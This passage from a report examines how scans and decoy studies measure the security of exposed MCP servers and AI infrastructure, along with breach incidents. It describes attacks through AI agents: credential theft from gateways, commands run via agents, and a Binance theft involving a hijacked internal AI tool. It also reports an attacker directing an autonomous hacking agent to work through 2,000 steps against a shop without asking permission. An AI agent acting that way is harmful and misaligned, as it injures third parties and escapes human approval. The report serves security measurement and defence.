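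The two middle rows are the closest parallel to a scan of AI components. A GitLab server that a company left open resembles an internal MCP server exposed by accident, since researchers can see either private system only because someone made a mistake. Using the 12% to estimate the rate for all internal repositories would have given little more than a third of the 32.2% that GitGuardian measured from inside. The two groups of repositories may come from different kinds of company, and GitGuardian's paying customers may have unusual code. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that accidentally exposed systems are representative of hidden ones.

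Secrets also turn up in places where agents now work. In 2025, 28% of the incidents that GitGuardian recorded at companies were entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. It rated 56.7% of these critical, compared with 43.7% of incidents found only in code. In Stacklok's December survey, 62% of software companies wanted to connect agents to documentation systems such as Confluence, and 37% to Slack or Microsoft Teams. An agent with access to those tools may read a password that an engineer pasted there during an outage.

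Malicious software called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through packages that developers install and collected secrets from the machines it reached. GitGuardian analysed the data, which gave a rare view of 6,943 individual machines, and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. The machines are not a random sample of laptops, because all of them had installed an infected package and 59% were automated build systems. But a malicious local server might find similar secrets, since it can usually read the same files.

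Setup instructions for MCP servers often include putting a key directly into a configuration file. In 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Catalogue scans cannot count the same kind of files on the computers of people who never uploaded them.

### Which way the difference runs

The evidence from secrets suggests that private systems are worse than public ones, but private systems may be more likely to require logins. The software company Zuplo surveyed people who build MCP servers and reports that a quarter of the servers have no authentication, versus about 40% in the most comparable public scans. Builders may overstate their precautions, though, and their answers presumably cover public servers too.

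Private deployments probably differ from public ones in opposite directions, depending on the question:

| Question | Private compared with public | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can a stranger connect directly? | Much less often | Follows from being private, apart from attacks through a browser or the local network |
| Is there no login? | Unknown | Zuplo's quarter, against about 40% in public scans |
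| Does it hold powerful credentials? | Probably more often | GitGuardian's internal repositories and the systems that companies connect |
| Does it take in text from outsiders? | Unknown, but common | 82% of installations in Pluto's data |

If a scan finds that 40% of the servers it reaches have no login, the share among private deployments could be higher or lower. Hiding a server makes it harder to reach but not harder to misuse once someone reaches it, so the common argument that companies' hidden deployments must be safer doesn't hold. A team that relies on the company firewall has less reason to add a login, which may leave the server open to any intruder or misled agent that gets inside.

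Staff at companies like Cloudflare check each server before it goes into use, so hidden deployments are not necessarily worse than public ones. Suppose that 5% of private servers in well-governed companies have a serious weakness and 60% of the others do. The overall rate is 16% if well-governed companies run 80% of all private servers, and 49% if they run 20%. Both of these invented cases are plausible, so the private rate could be lower or higher than a public rate of 40%. In the July survey, five respondents in 100 had governed production and nine had production with little oversight, far too few to say how common each type is. Any estimate that combines public and private rates will depend heavily on the share of private servers that well-governed companies run.

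Wiz could answer part of the question with data it may already have. It could draw a random sample of private MCP servers from its customers' accounts, request each server's tool list from inside the network without credentials, and compare the share that return it with the 70% for exposed servers. A sample of 400 servers would give a margin of error of about five percentage points. The customers would have to agree to the test, and the result would cover only Wiz's customers.

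## Estimating beyond what was scanned

A network scan covers only public servers, so a rate for all deployments also needs a figure for the private ones. The two combine as a weighted average:

overall rate = s × public rate + (1 − s) × private rate

Here s is the share of all deployments that are public. Suppose that s is 10% and that 40% of public servers have no login. The public servers then contribute 4 percentage points to the overall rate of servers without a login. The private servers could contribute anywhere from 0 to 90 points, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 4% to 94%. These are worst-case bounds again, with private servers in place of untested ones. If s is only 1%, the range runs from 0.4% to 99.4%, so the scan barely narrows it.

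### Which inside data would help most

Nobody knows s or the public rate exactly. The table starts with a researcher who thinks s is between 5% and 20% and the public rate is between 30% and 50%. Each later row adds one piece of information to that starting point. The last two rows allow for sampling error.

| What the researcher learns | Possible overall rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1.5% to 97.5% |
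| The public rate is exactly 40% | 2% to 97% |
| s is exactly 10% | 3% to 95% |
| 10 of 20 randomly chosen private servers have no login | 27% to 72% |
| 200 of 400 randomly chosen private servers have no login | 42% to 55% |

A perfect scan of the public internet would narrow the range by about one point, while testing 20 random private servers from the inside would narrow it by more than half.

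The formula gives wrong answers if its terms are based on different units or definitions. Wiz found that about one in six cloud environments with MCP exposed a server, but s is the share of servers exposed, not the share of environments. If 600 environments run ten servers each and 100 environments expose one server each, one environment in six has an exposed server, yet s is 100 out of 6,000, or 1.7%. The public and private rates also need the same definition. Averaging the share of public servers without OAuth with the share of private servers that need no password would produce a meaningless number.

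### Estimating a total from two overlapping lists

To work out s, a researcher needs the total number of deployments, including those on no list. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake, and they often solve it by capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later make a second catch. If 20 of the 100 fish in the second catch carry a mark, the first catch probably took about a fifth of the lake's fish. If the first catch was also 100 fish, the lake holds about 500.

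Zander, Andrew and colleagues (2013), in *Estimating IPv4 Address Space Usage with Capture-Recapture*, give the general formula:

N = M × C / R

M is the number caught the first time, C the number caught the second time, and R the number caught both times.

Padilla does not use this method but publishes the counts needed for it. The scan of 21 July 2026 confirmed 464 MCP servers, the scan of 24 July confirmed 296, and 271 appeared in both. The formula gives 464 × 296 / 271, or about 507 servers in total. Padilla's four runs together found more than that, 640 different servers, and Censys had over 21,000 on record in May, more than 40 times the estimate.

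The formula fails here because it assumes that the two catches are independent, every server is equally easy to catch, and the population does not change between catches.

Padilla's two runs were far from independent because both drew candidates from the same eleven sources and confirmed them with the same test. A server missing from all eleven sources could not appear in either run. At best, 507 is an estimate of how many servers Padilla's software could find.

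Even if the sources were independent, the estimate could still be too low, because some servers are much easier to find than others. Suppose that 1,000 servers exist, of which 200 are easy to find and 800 are hard. Each scan has a 90% chance of finding each easy server and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. Two independent scans would each find about 220 servers, with about 164 in both. The formula gives 220 × 220 / 164, or 295 servers, less than a third of the true number. The estimate is low because both scans find mostly the same easy servers, which makes the overlap large.

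Churn, by contrast, raises the estimate. Suppose a scan finds all 500 servers that are running, then 200 shut down and 200 new ones start. A second complete scan also finds 500, 300 of which the first scan also found. The formula gives 833, although only 700 servers ever existed. Churn should therefore have made the estimate from Padilla's runs too high. The estimate was far too low, so the shared sources and unequal chances must have had a much larger effect.

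The estimate also depends on which runs are compared. At most 61 of the 140 servers in the second run reappeared among the 464 in the third, so those two runs give an estimate of at least 1,065, twice the other estimate.

### How researchers estimated the number of IPv4 addresses in use

Capture-recapture works better with several lists from very different sources. *Capturing Ghosts* (Zander, Andrew and Armitage, 2014) used it to estimate that 1.2 billion IPv4 addresses were in use, about 45% of the addresses that internet routers can reach.

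The team had pinged every allocated address, but many machines ignore pings, so it added addresses from logs of other activity, including Wikipedia edits, spam reports, connections to the Steam gaming platform and traffic at an Australian university. Home computers seldom answer pings but often appear in gaming logs, where servers, which often answer pings, are rare. In the 2013 study, the team found 525 million addresses with pings and 714 million with all the sources together, and estimated a total of 950 to 1,090 million.

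The researchers did not rely on the two-list formula, because they knew that some of their sources tended to catch the same machines. They used log-linear models, which need at least three lists. With three lists, every address that anyone has seen belongs to one of seven groups, such as "on list 1 only" or "on lists 1 and 2 but not 3". Addresses on no list form an eighth group of unknown size. The model allows any two lists to be correlated but assumes that no further dependence involves all three. The size of the eighth group is then:

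unseen = n₁₂₃ × n₁ × n₂ × n₃ / (n₁₂ × n₁₃ × n₂₃)

Each n is the number of addresses on exactly the lists in its subscript, so n₁₂ counts those on lists 1 and 2 but not on list 3.

The estimate can depend heavily on which correlations the researcher includes. In the invented example, a third scan with the same chances would bring the number of different servers found to about 314. A model that treats the scans as independent puts the total at about 325, while a model with a correlation for every pair of scans fits the seven groups perfectly but gives about 1,650. The true number is 1,000, so a perfect fit does not make an estimate reliable. *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework* reports the same difficulty in disease studies, where different models often give widely different totals.

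 The same 2023 paper adds that a log-linear model rules out many possible totals by design, whatever the data.

Zander, Andrew and Armitage (2017) had two good checks on the estimates in *Collaborative and Privacy-Preserving Estimation of IP Address Space Utilisation*. For seven networks whose usage they knew, their estimates were much closer to the true figures than the counts of observed addresses were, in some cases ten times closer. The second check was another type of model, which sorts addresses into hidden classes with different chances of detection. It gave an estimate of 1.24 billion for the end of 2014, against 1.17 billion from the log-linear model.

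The other check, *Beyond Counting* by Richter, Smaragdakis and colleagues, counted 1.2 billion different addresses during 2015 in the server logs of Akamai, which delivers web content for other companies. The logs leave out most routers and many servers, so the true total was probably somewhat higher. They also confirm that outside probes can miss many addresses. In October 2015, over 40% of some 950 million addresses were active in the logs but did not answer pings.

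For MCP, the comparable approach would be to combine a network scan with records from device-security software, cloud companies and the gateways that route agents' traffic. Companies are unlikely to share such records with one another, but Zander and colleagues worked around this in their own study. Each company encrypts its list of addresses with its own key, and the others then encrypt it again with theirs. The order of encryption doesn't affect the result, so an address on two lists ends up as the same code on both, and the companies can count the matches without learning which addresses they are. Netflix contributed its customers' addresses this way.

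The method needs an identifier that every list records in the same form. IPv4 addresses work well on the public internet, but a local MCP server has none. Capture-recapture also estimates only the number of systems that at least one source could have detected. Zander and colleagues exclude devices such as a printer behind a firewall that never contacts the outside world, and outside scanners can't detect a private MCP server either. Adding more of these scanners would therefore improve an estimate of the public total but would not help estimate s.

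The method may be more useful inside one organisation, where several systems record what agents do. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for applying it to incomplete logs. The study used only synthetic data, so it is not yet known how often real logs meet these conditions.

### Adjusting the mix

Another way to get from a scan to a larger population is to reweight the results, as pollsters do when they have interviewed too many older people. The researcher divides the servers into groups, measures the rate in each, and combines the rates according to each group's share of the whole population:

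adjusted rate = W₁ × rate₁ + W₂ × rate₂ + … + Wₖ × rateₖ

W₁ is the first group's share of the population, and the shares add up to 1.

Suppose two hosting providers run 1,000 servers each. A scan finds 500 servers at provider A, 30% of them without a login, and 125 at provider B, 80% of them without a login. Overall, 250 of the 625 servers found, or 40%, have no login. Since each provider has half of the servers, the adjusted rate is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80%, or 55%.

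The adjusted figure is right only if the servers the scan missed at each provider resemble the ones it found. If the 500 missing servers at provider A all have logins and block scanners, A's true rate is 15% and the overall rate is 47.5%. The adjusted figure is then 7.5 points too high, while the original was 7.5 points too low. Reweighting corrected for the mix of providers, which the researcher could see, but not for the difference between servers that block scanners and servers that don't.

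A server's country and hosting provider are fairly easy to see from outside. It is usually harder to see whether a security team looks after the server or whether it holds real customer data, and these two traits probably have more to do with its security. Reweighting also needs at least some results from every group. If private servers are 90% of the population and the scan includes none, there is no rate for private servers to multiply by 90%.

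### Weighting tools by downloads

Weighting a catalogue scan's results by use can change them considerably, because a few popular entries account for most installations. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 MCP servers listed on GitHub and the Smithery registry, and had a language model classify them. Software development and other IT work accounts for 67% of the tools. Servers mainly for that work make up 68% of all servers but receive 90% of the downloads.

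| | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for software and IT work | 67% | 94% |
| Tools that change something, such as editing a file or sending an email | 36% | 65% |
| Tools that only read data | 51% | 32% |
| Tools that give broad access, such as control of a web browser | 14% | 45% |

For security, the second and fourth rows matter most. If a flaw affected 20% of the tools that change something and no others, it would affect about 7% of all tools in the catalogue, but 13% after weighting by downloads. An unweighted scan would understate by almost half how often users install a flawed tool.

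Weighting by downloads also gives well-known companies more influence. Servers published by registered businesses such as PayPal or GitHub, which Stein classes as official, provide under 5% of the tools but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads. If their code is better than average, an unweighted scan makes typical installations look worse than they are.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, as Stein acknowledges. An agent may call a tool a thousand times a day after a single download. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures, and those figures come from two package registries used by developers, which biases them towards software work. On Smithery, which also counts uses of servers hosted elsewhere, IT tools account for 80% of uses, compared with 90% in the download figures.

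Country weights are weaker still. Stein had download data by country for 528 servers, from one registry with mostly Western users. The United States accounts for about half of those downloads, but the paper gives China's share as 5% in one place and 11% in another. A researcher adjusting a scan by country would give Chinese servers about twice as much weight using the higher figure.

Weighting by download counts also cannot make a network scan representative. The counts cover packages that people install, mostly to run as local servers, whereas a network scan finds remote servers that many users may share without downloading anything.

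### Why a larger scan does not fix the problem

Many readers will trust a scan of 20,000 servers more than a test of 200. In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity that shows when they should not. It breaks the error of any sample's average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample. σ is the standard deviation of the property across the population, which is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no property such as having no login. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and having the property. This formula gives the same result as the earlier one for missing hosts, which multiplied the share missed by the difference between found and missed servers, but it makes a scan easier to compare with a random sample.

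In a random sample, being chosen has nothing to do with the property, so ρ is zero on average and chance makes it only slightly different. In a sample that people or software selected, ρ can stay well away from zero however much data they collect. A random sample that would typically be as far off has this size:

equivalent random sample = (σ / error)²

In the earlier case, 10% of servers are public and 40% of those have no login. If 50% of private servers have no login, the overall rate is 49%, so even a flawless census of every public server gives an estimate nine points too low. The correlation ρ between being public and having no login is only −0.06, but the census is no more accurate than a random sample of about 31 servers. That sample size is the square of the standard deviation divided by the census error, (0.5 / 0.09)², and it is the same whether the census covers 20,000 servers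 or 20 million.

In 2021, two very large American surveys of COVID-19 vaccination were much less accurate than a small poll. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) compared all three with the figure that government records later provided. In May 2021, a survey that recruited people through Facebook and had about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's survey, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, was 14 points too high. The Axios-Ipsos poll, with about 1,000 responses a week from a carefully recruited panel, was much closer.

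With about 250 million adults in the country, a correlation of roughly 0.01 between answering the Facebook survey and being vaccinated is enough to produce an error of 17 points. By the formula above, the survey was about as accurate as a random sample of nine people. The usual margin of error for 250,000 responses is about 0.2 points, so the survey's size made a badly wrong estimate look precise.

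A scan can have the same false precision. The usual margin of error for Zhou and colleagues' 40.55% of 7,973 servers is about one point, but that margin accounts only for random sampling error, and they did not choose the servers at random.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the Facebook survey's designers, argues that Meng's framework ignores errors other than sampling bias and does not help to judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. Both points apply to scans. A test that mislabels servers adds an error unrelated to which servers the scan found. A scan that is ten points too low every month can still detect a rise of five points. But it is hard to hold the bias constant in scans of AI components, because scanning companies keep changing which products they look for and how they recognise them.

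### Small random samples

If the bias comes from how servers get into the sample, a smaller but fairly chosen sample can give a better estimate. For public servers, a subsampled scan can provide one. The 0.1% sample considered earlier would contain too few MCP servers to be useful, but a 1% sample could contain up to about 210, giving a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points. At the 26.5 million probes a second that Durumeric and colleagues report for Censys, sending the probes for a 1% sample would take about 30 hours. The scan would still miss servers that respond only to a hostname, so those would need a separate sample.

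Random selection also helps with servers that a scan has found but cannot test. No researcher can contact the owners of 8,000 servers, follow up and arrange access, but a small team could do so for 200 chosen at random. Learning what is behind the logins of most of those 200 would be more useful than running an automated test that stops at the login on all 8,000.

Private servers require a sample of organisations. A researcher could draw companies at random from a business register, ask each for permission, and count and test its MCP servers from the inside. The servers of one company tend to be alike, because the same staff set them up, so each extra server from the same company adds less information. Survey statisticians allow for this with the formula:

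effective sample = servers tested / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

Here m is the number of servers tested per company, and c is the correlation between servers in the same company. With 20 servers from each of 100 companies and a correlation of 0.3, the 2,000 servers give about as much precision as 300 independent ones, and the margin of error is just under six points. Testing the same number of servers as five from each of 400 companies would cut the margin to about three points.

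Refusals are the main danger, because they can bias a study even when the companies invited are chosen at random. If only a quarter of the companies agree to take part, and 30% of their servers have no login compared with 50% at the companies that refuse, the study will report 30% when the true rate is 45%. That 15-point error is larger than the nine-point error of the census of public servers in the earlier example.

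To reduce this bias, the researcher could pick a small random group of the companies that refused and try much harder to persuade them, for example by offering a guarantee of anonymity or a free security report. If most of that group then agreed, its results could represent all the companies that refused. In the example, a group of 30 would probably be enough to show that the refusers' servers were much less protected. An industry regulator would have an easier task because it can require answers.

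## From exposure to actual harm

An insurer could not work out how much harm to expect from a count of weak deployments alone, even if the count were exact and included private deployments. A weakness leads to a loss only if an attacker finds the deployment, uses the weakness, reaches something of value, and gets past any remaining controls, such as a limit on what a stolen key can do.

### How one server can outweigh 500

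The chance that a deployment causes a loss in a given year is the product of these steps:

chance of loss = found × used × reaches value × controls fail

Each term is the chance of that step if the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a company leaves open a server that connects an agent to its customer database. If there is an 80% chance that an attacker finds the server, a 50% chance that the attacker uses it, a 50% chance that the attack reaches the database, and a 10% chance that the remaining controls fail, the chance of a loss is 2%.

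The table applies the earlier formula for expected harm, chance times loss, to this server and to 500 demonstration servers. Attackers misuse the demonstration servers more often, but the owners lose little.

| | Servers | Chance of a loss per year | Loss each time | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 500 | 20% | $200 | $20,000 |
| Customer database | 1 | 2% | $5 million | $100,000 |

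A scan would find 501 open servers. Adding a login to all 500 demonstrations would cut that count by 99.8% but the expected loss by only a sixth. The other five-sixths of the loss comes from the database server, and closing it would lower the count by only one.

A small random sample is a poor way to estimate total harm when one server accounts for most of it, though it works well for estimating a percentage. A researcher who examines 50 of the 501 servers has about a one in ten chance of picking the database server. Scaled up to all 501, the sample gives an estimate of about $20,000 without that server and about $1 million with it, while the correct total is $120,000. It would be better to examine every server whose tools suggest sensitive data and sample only the rest.

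Nobody has measured all four steps for AI components. Wiz found that about 10% of exposed company servers lead to a sensitive system, which is relevant to the third step. Most of the evidence on the first two steps comes from decoys.

### Attacks on 18 misconfigured applications in 2021

The most useful decoy study for comparing exposure with attacks, *No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (Karl, Musch and colleagues, Internet Measurement Conference 2022), predates MCP. It examined 25 popular open-source applications and found 18 that could give strangers administrative control if badly configured. The researchers put each of the 18 online in that state, on its own cloud machine, for four weeks from 9 June 2021. They counted an attack only when somebody ran a system command.

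Attackers hit seven of the 18 applications, with 2,195 attacks from 160 addresses. They compromised Hadoop, a data-processing system, in less than an hour, WordPress in about three hours and Docker in under seven. The other four took at least two days. In a sample of compromised machines that the researchers examined, most attackers had mined cryptocurrency. Five attackers accounted for over two-thirds of the attacks.

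The same team had scanned the IPv4 internet six days before the decoys went up and found 4,221 vulnerable copies of these applications. The table shows the six applications with the most vulnerable copies.

| Application | Vulnerable copies on the internet | Attacks on the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Nomad | 729 | 0 |
| Docker | 657 | 132 |
| Hadoop | 556 | 1,921 |
| Kubernetes | 495 | 0 |
| phpMyAdmin | 396 | 0 |
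| WordPress | 345 | 9 |

Nomad had the largest number of vulnerable copies of any application, but nobody attacked the Nomad decoy. Of the 4,221 vulnerable copies, 2,213 (52%) ran software whose decoy drew no attacks.

Those copies may still be attacked. The study had one decoy per application, and seeing no attacks in four weeks is consistent with a true average of up to three in that period. At three attacks every four weeks, nearly every exposed copy would be attacked within a year. Attackers also change targets. During the study, one mining campaign that had concentrated on Docker was spreading to Hadoop.

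Attackers also choose targets by address. *Cloud Watching* (Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues, 2023) studied traffic to decoys on cloud and university networks. Addresses that had once hosted a service listed by Shodan or Censys drew seven times as many exploits as addresses that never had. Many studies of AI components use the same two indexes to find deployments. The deployments they find may therefore face more attacks than the ones they miss, and in that case a rate of harm measured on the deployments found would be too high for the rest.

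### Probing and exploitation of model servers

GreyNoise, a company that sells data on internet scanning, reported 91,403 "attack sessions" against its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of these (88%) in eleven days, sending harmless prompts such as a greeting or a question about the number of US states. GreyNoise judges that a professional attacker was building a list of badly configured gateways that give access to commercial models. Its main evidence is that both addresses had a long history of trying known exploits.

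The other campaign that GreyNoise describes did attempt exploitation, by trying to make the decoys connect to outside addresses that the callers controlled. GreyNoise thinks the callers were probably security researchers or bounty hunters, although it adds that the scale suggests some were pushing the limits. It gives no total for this campaign, but excluding the harmless prompts leaves only 10,934 sessions. At least 88% of the headline figure was therefore probing, and on GreyNoise's reading much of the rest may not have been criminal.

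In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four Ollama decoys for 84 days from 29 June 2026, two on a commercial cloud and two on a university network. The decoys recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

| What the callers did | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for information about the server or its models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Sent a prompt or other input to a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
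| Tried to download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

More than half of the prompts were simple sums, probably sent to check that a model was answering. Most attempts to download a model also looked like tests, in this case of whether downloads were allowed. Roughly 100 requests had a file path or web address in place of a model's name, to try to read files on the machine or make it contact another system. Another 121 were attempts to create a model, some with commands to install mining software. These two groups together made up less than 0.1% of the traffic.

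The 0.1% leaves out people who only wanted free use of a model, and the decoys were poorly suited to catching them. The decoys had no real model behind them and gave canned or simple answers, so anyone who wanted useful work from them would soon have left. The remaining traffic also includes research scanners, of which Elzer and colleagues name Shodan and Censys as examples. Some of the apparently hostile interest in Ollama therefore comes from the companies that count Ollama servers.

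The SANS Internet Storm Center describes two weeks of requests for MCP servers, model servers and AI configuration files on a machine that had none of them. A large number of probes is therefore evidence that attackers are searching, but a poor measure of how many vulnerable servers they find.

Exploitation makes up a larger share of the traffic on decoys that imitate AI gateways, probably because gateways hold valuable credentials. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, stores the keys for the many commercial models it passes prompts to. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on a network of AI decoys. Almost 3,000 were attempts to steal LiteLLM's keys through one flaw, and nearly 600 used another flaw, which attackers began to exploit within five days of its publication. Together, these make up over a third of the total. Zenity, which sells protection for AI systems,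 does not break down the remaining attempts.

### From no attacks on MCP to 24 intruders

Attackers' interest in MCP servers grew quickly. In autumn 2025, GreyNoise set up three kinds of MCP decoy: one without a login, one that required a key, and one whose key was left exposed to visitors. Scanners found every decoy within days, but nobody attempted an attack specific to MCP.

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions around the turn of the year against decoys run by the security company Pillar. By the end of January, searches for MCP servers made up 60% of the attack traffic Pillar recorded, according to Techzine.

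OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform*, a summary reposted from a threat-sharing feed, describes an MCP decoy with no login that researchers ran between May and July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it, 596 of them communicated using the protocol, and 24 exploited it. Those 24 ran 628 commands, read 255 files and looked up stored secrets 248 times. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. The summary does not name the researchers, so it is weaker evidence than a published study.

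Only 2.4% of the sources exploited the decoy, but that share matters little to the owner of a real server, because one intruder is enough to cause harm. If that decoy was typical, an open MCP server that lets callers run commands can expect about 24 intruders in three months and is almost certain to get at least one.

Only about 90 of the MCP servers that Censys counted clearly offered a way to run commands, so the rest are less useful to an intruder. An open server that only looks up train times would probably attract the same probes but far less exploitation. Nobody seems to have tested this by running matched decoys with and without command execution.

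Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* advises companies to treat any AI component reachable from the internet without a login as already compromised. Attackers took over Wiz's decoys to mine cryptocurrency, steal keys and run commands through agents, so the advice is sensible for the kinds of software Wiz imitated. But it would be wrong to conclude that all such components have been compromised, because Wiz publishes no attack counts and the 2021 study found no attacks on 11 of 18 applications.

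### What happens after a break-in

Decoys can also show what attackers do with what they take. hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, planted fake Amazon cloud credentials on a group of decoys. Over six days, six machines rented from Google took 53 of them and tried to use each on Amazon's cheapest AI model within ten seconds. A rule attached to the credentials blocked every request. In the terms of the formula, the first three steps succeeded and the last control held. A scan of those servers would have found the exposed files but could not have detected the rule.

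The same theft from an ordinary cloud account might have cost the owner a great deal, since the owner pays for whatever the thief runs. According to OffSeq's summary, attackers used three credentials from the decoy against a live Amazon account, twice to run AI models. Cohen and Fogel found that criminals resell this kind of access. The French security company Sekoia watched an attacker steal the credentials from a decoy running Flowise, a tool for building agents, and then try to misuse its agent.

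The loss can also fall on someone other than the server's owner. On one of Zenity's decoys, an attacker set up an autonomous hacking agent to attack a French online shop and told it to work through more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. On a real server, the owner might have lost only some computing time, while the shop faced the attack. The owner's expected-loss calculation would leave out the shop's losses, but a regulator's should include them. The demonstration servers in the invented example may therefore cost society more than $200 each time, although nobody has good data on how much more.

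### Do outside measurements predict breaches?

Insurers and large buyers already use outside measurements of a company's network to judge its risk, and research offers some support for this. Yang Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, collected 258 features of organisations' networks without their cooperation. Some were signs of neglect, such as misconfigured name servers, and others recorded spam, phishing and scanning from those networks. The researchers trained and tested a statistical model on more than 1,000 reported incidents from mid-2013 to the end of 2014. It correctly flagged 90% of the organisations that had an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of those that had none.

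The model's usefulness depends on how common incidents are. If 1% of 10,000 organisations have a reported incident in a year, the model flags 90 of the 100 victims and 990 of the other 9,900. Only about one in twelve flagged organisations has a reported incident, compared with about one in 900 unflagged organisations. An insurer could still use that difference to set prices.

*Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) used data on tens of thousands of organisations from Bitsight, a security ratings company. It found that externally visible problems were correlated with botnet infections inside the same organisation's network, though an infection is a milder outcome than a breach. In 2022 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared Bitsight's measurements with its own incident records and found that 14 of the measurements were significantly correlated with incidents. These studies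 came before MCP, so they cannot show whether an open MCP server predicts infections or other incidents.

These findings may be a poor guide to action because a problem visible from outside may only reflect a company's general security practice. Attackers don't break in through an expired certificate, but a team that lets certificates expire may also be slow to install updates. Company size can mislead in the same way, since a large company has more servers to misconfigure, attracts more attackers, and is more likely to have to report a breach.

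An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Of 1,000 companies, 200 are careless and have a 10% chance of a breach each year, while the other 800 are careful and have a 2% chance. Half of the careless companies and 5% of the careful ones have an open MCP server, and no attacker ever uses one.

| | Companies | Expected breaches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an open MCP server | 140 | 10.8 | 7.7% |
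| Without one | 860 | 25.2 | 2.9% |

Companies with an open server have breaches 2.6 times as often as companies without one, but a regulator who ordered all 140 servers closed would not prevent any breaches. An insurer could still use open servers to set premiums, at least until companies learned to hide their servers without improving anything else.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could match companies that have an open server with companies of the same size and industry that have a protected one, and follow both groups for a year. If the true breach rates were 6% and 3%, they would need about 750 companies in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Matching would not remove every hidden difference in how careful the companies are, so it would also help to follow companies that closed their servers.

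### Could a scan have shown the weakness beforehand?

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance said the attackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool, and one of its internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). It has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*).

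No public scan would have shown any of this in advance. Scans cannot detect what happens in a job interview or on a developer's computer. An internal tool normally has no public address, so a count of exposed AI components on the day before the theft would not have included Binance's.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacked AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The attackers might have found another way in without the tool.

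An attacker broke into Mittwald, a German web-hosting company, through a reachable MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their hosting accounts. The attacker found a flaw in the server, read the session tokens of customers who had used it, and compromised 56 customer projects, according to David's (2026) summary of the company's incident report in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*. A session token proves that a user has already logged in, so an attacker who has one does not need the password.

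A network scan could have found Mittwald's server, since customers had to reach it. But a server that manages accounts presumably requires a login, so the scan would have classified it as protected. Finding the flaw would have taken testing the server's code or logging in as a customer. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI tools, but its only evidence is the timing of entries in its logs.

In one case, a scan did reveal the weakness first. Censys found roughly 90 servers that exposed a tool for running commands, and 39 of them gave the tool the same name, according to Forkast. On 27 May 2026, Censys warned that such servers might end up in a botnet. Seven weeks later, details emerged of a botnet called NadMesh, which had that tool name at the top of its list of exploits. The botnet's operator claims to have collected 3,811 Amazon keys, but that figure comes from the operator's own dashboard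 and covers all of NadMesh's methods, so it does not show how many of the 90 servers were compromised.

A network scan does not detect attacks in which the victim installs the malware. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), the security company Apiiro found that the servers downloaded the malware as soon as an AI application started them, before it had called any tool. Part of the malware replaces a copied wallet address with the thieves' own, and their 23 wallets have received about $49,900 since February.

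A catalogue scan could have caught these servers, because the code that starts the download is public on GitHub. The malware arrives encrypted, and only when the server runs, so a scanner would need to treat the download as suspicious or run the server in isolation and watch it.

| Incident | Network scan beforehand | Catalogue scan beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Binance | No | No |
| Mittwald | Would show the server but not the flaw | Only if the server's code was public |
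| NadMesh | Yes, Censys listed servers of this kind | Could show which projects offer such a tool |
| Fake servers on GitHub | No | Yes, with a check on what the code does when it starts |

The Binance theft was about 126,000 times as large as the fake-server theft, so any total of losses from AI-related incidents in 2026 depends almost entirely on whether the Binance theft counts as AI-related.

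### Initial access in breach data

Four cases are too few to show how often breaches begin in a way that a scan could detect, but larger collections of breaches give a rough idea. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* covers breaches in the year to October 2024, and *M-Trends 2025* covers the intrusions that Mandiant, which is part of Google, investigated in 2024.

| How the attacker first got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
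|---|---|---|
| Exploited a software flaw | 20% | 33% |
| Used stolen or guessed credentials | 22% | 16% |
| Phishing | 16% | 14% |

Verizon's figures exclude breaches caused by staff mistakes or misuse. The top row is closest to what a network scan detects, so perhaps a fifth to a third of intrusions began with a weakness a scan might have found. The true share is lower because attackers exploit some flaws before anyone knows to look for them. A scan might also find the login page where a thief used a stolen password, but it could not detect that the password had been stolen. These breaches happened before companies widely used AI agents, and neither breakdown has a category for AI components.

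The two companies disagree about which route is most common mainly because they see different breaches. Mandiant learns about victims that hire it, while Verizon combines cases from many contributors. Neither collection is a random sample of all breaches.

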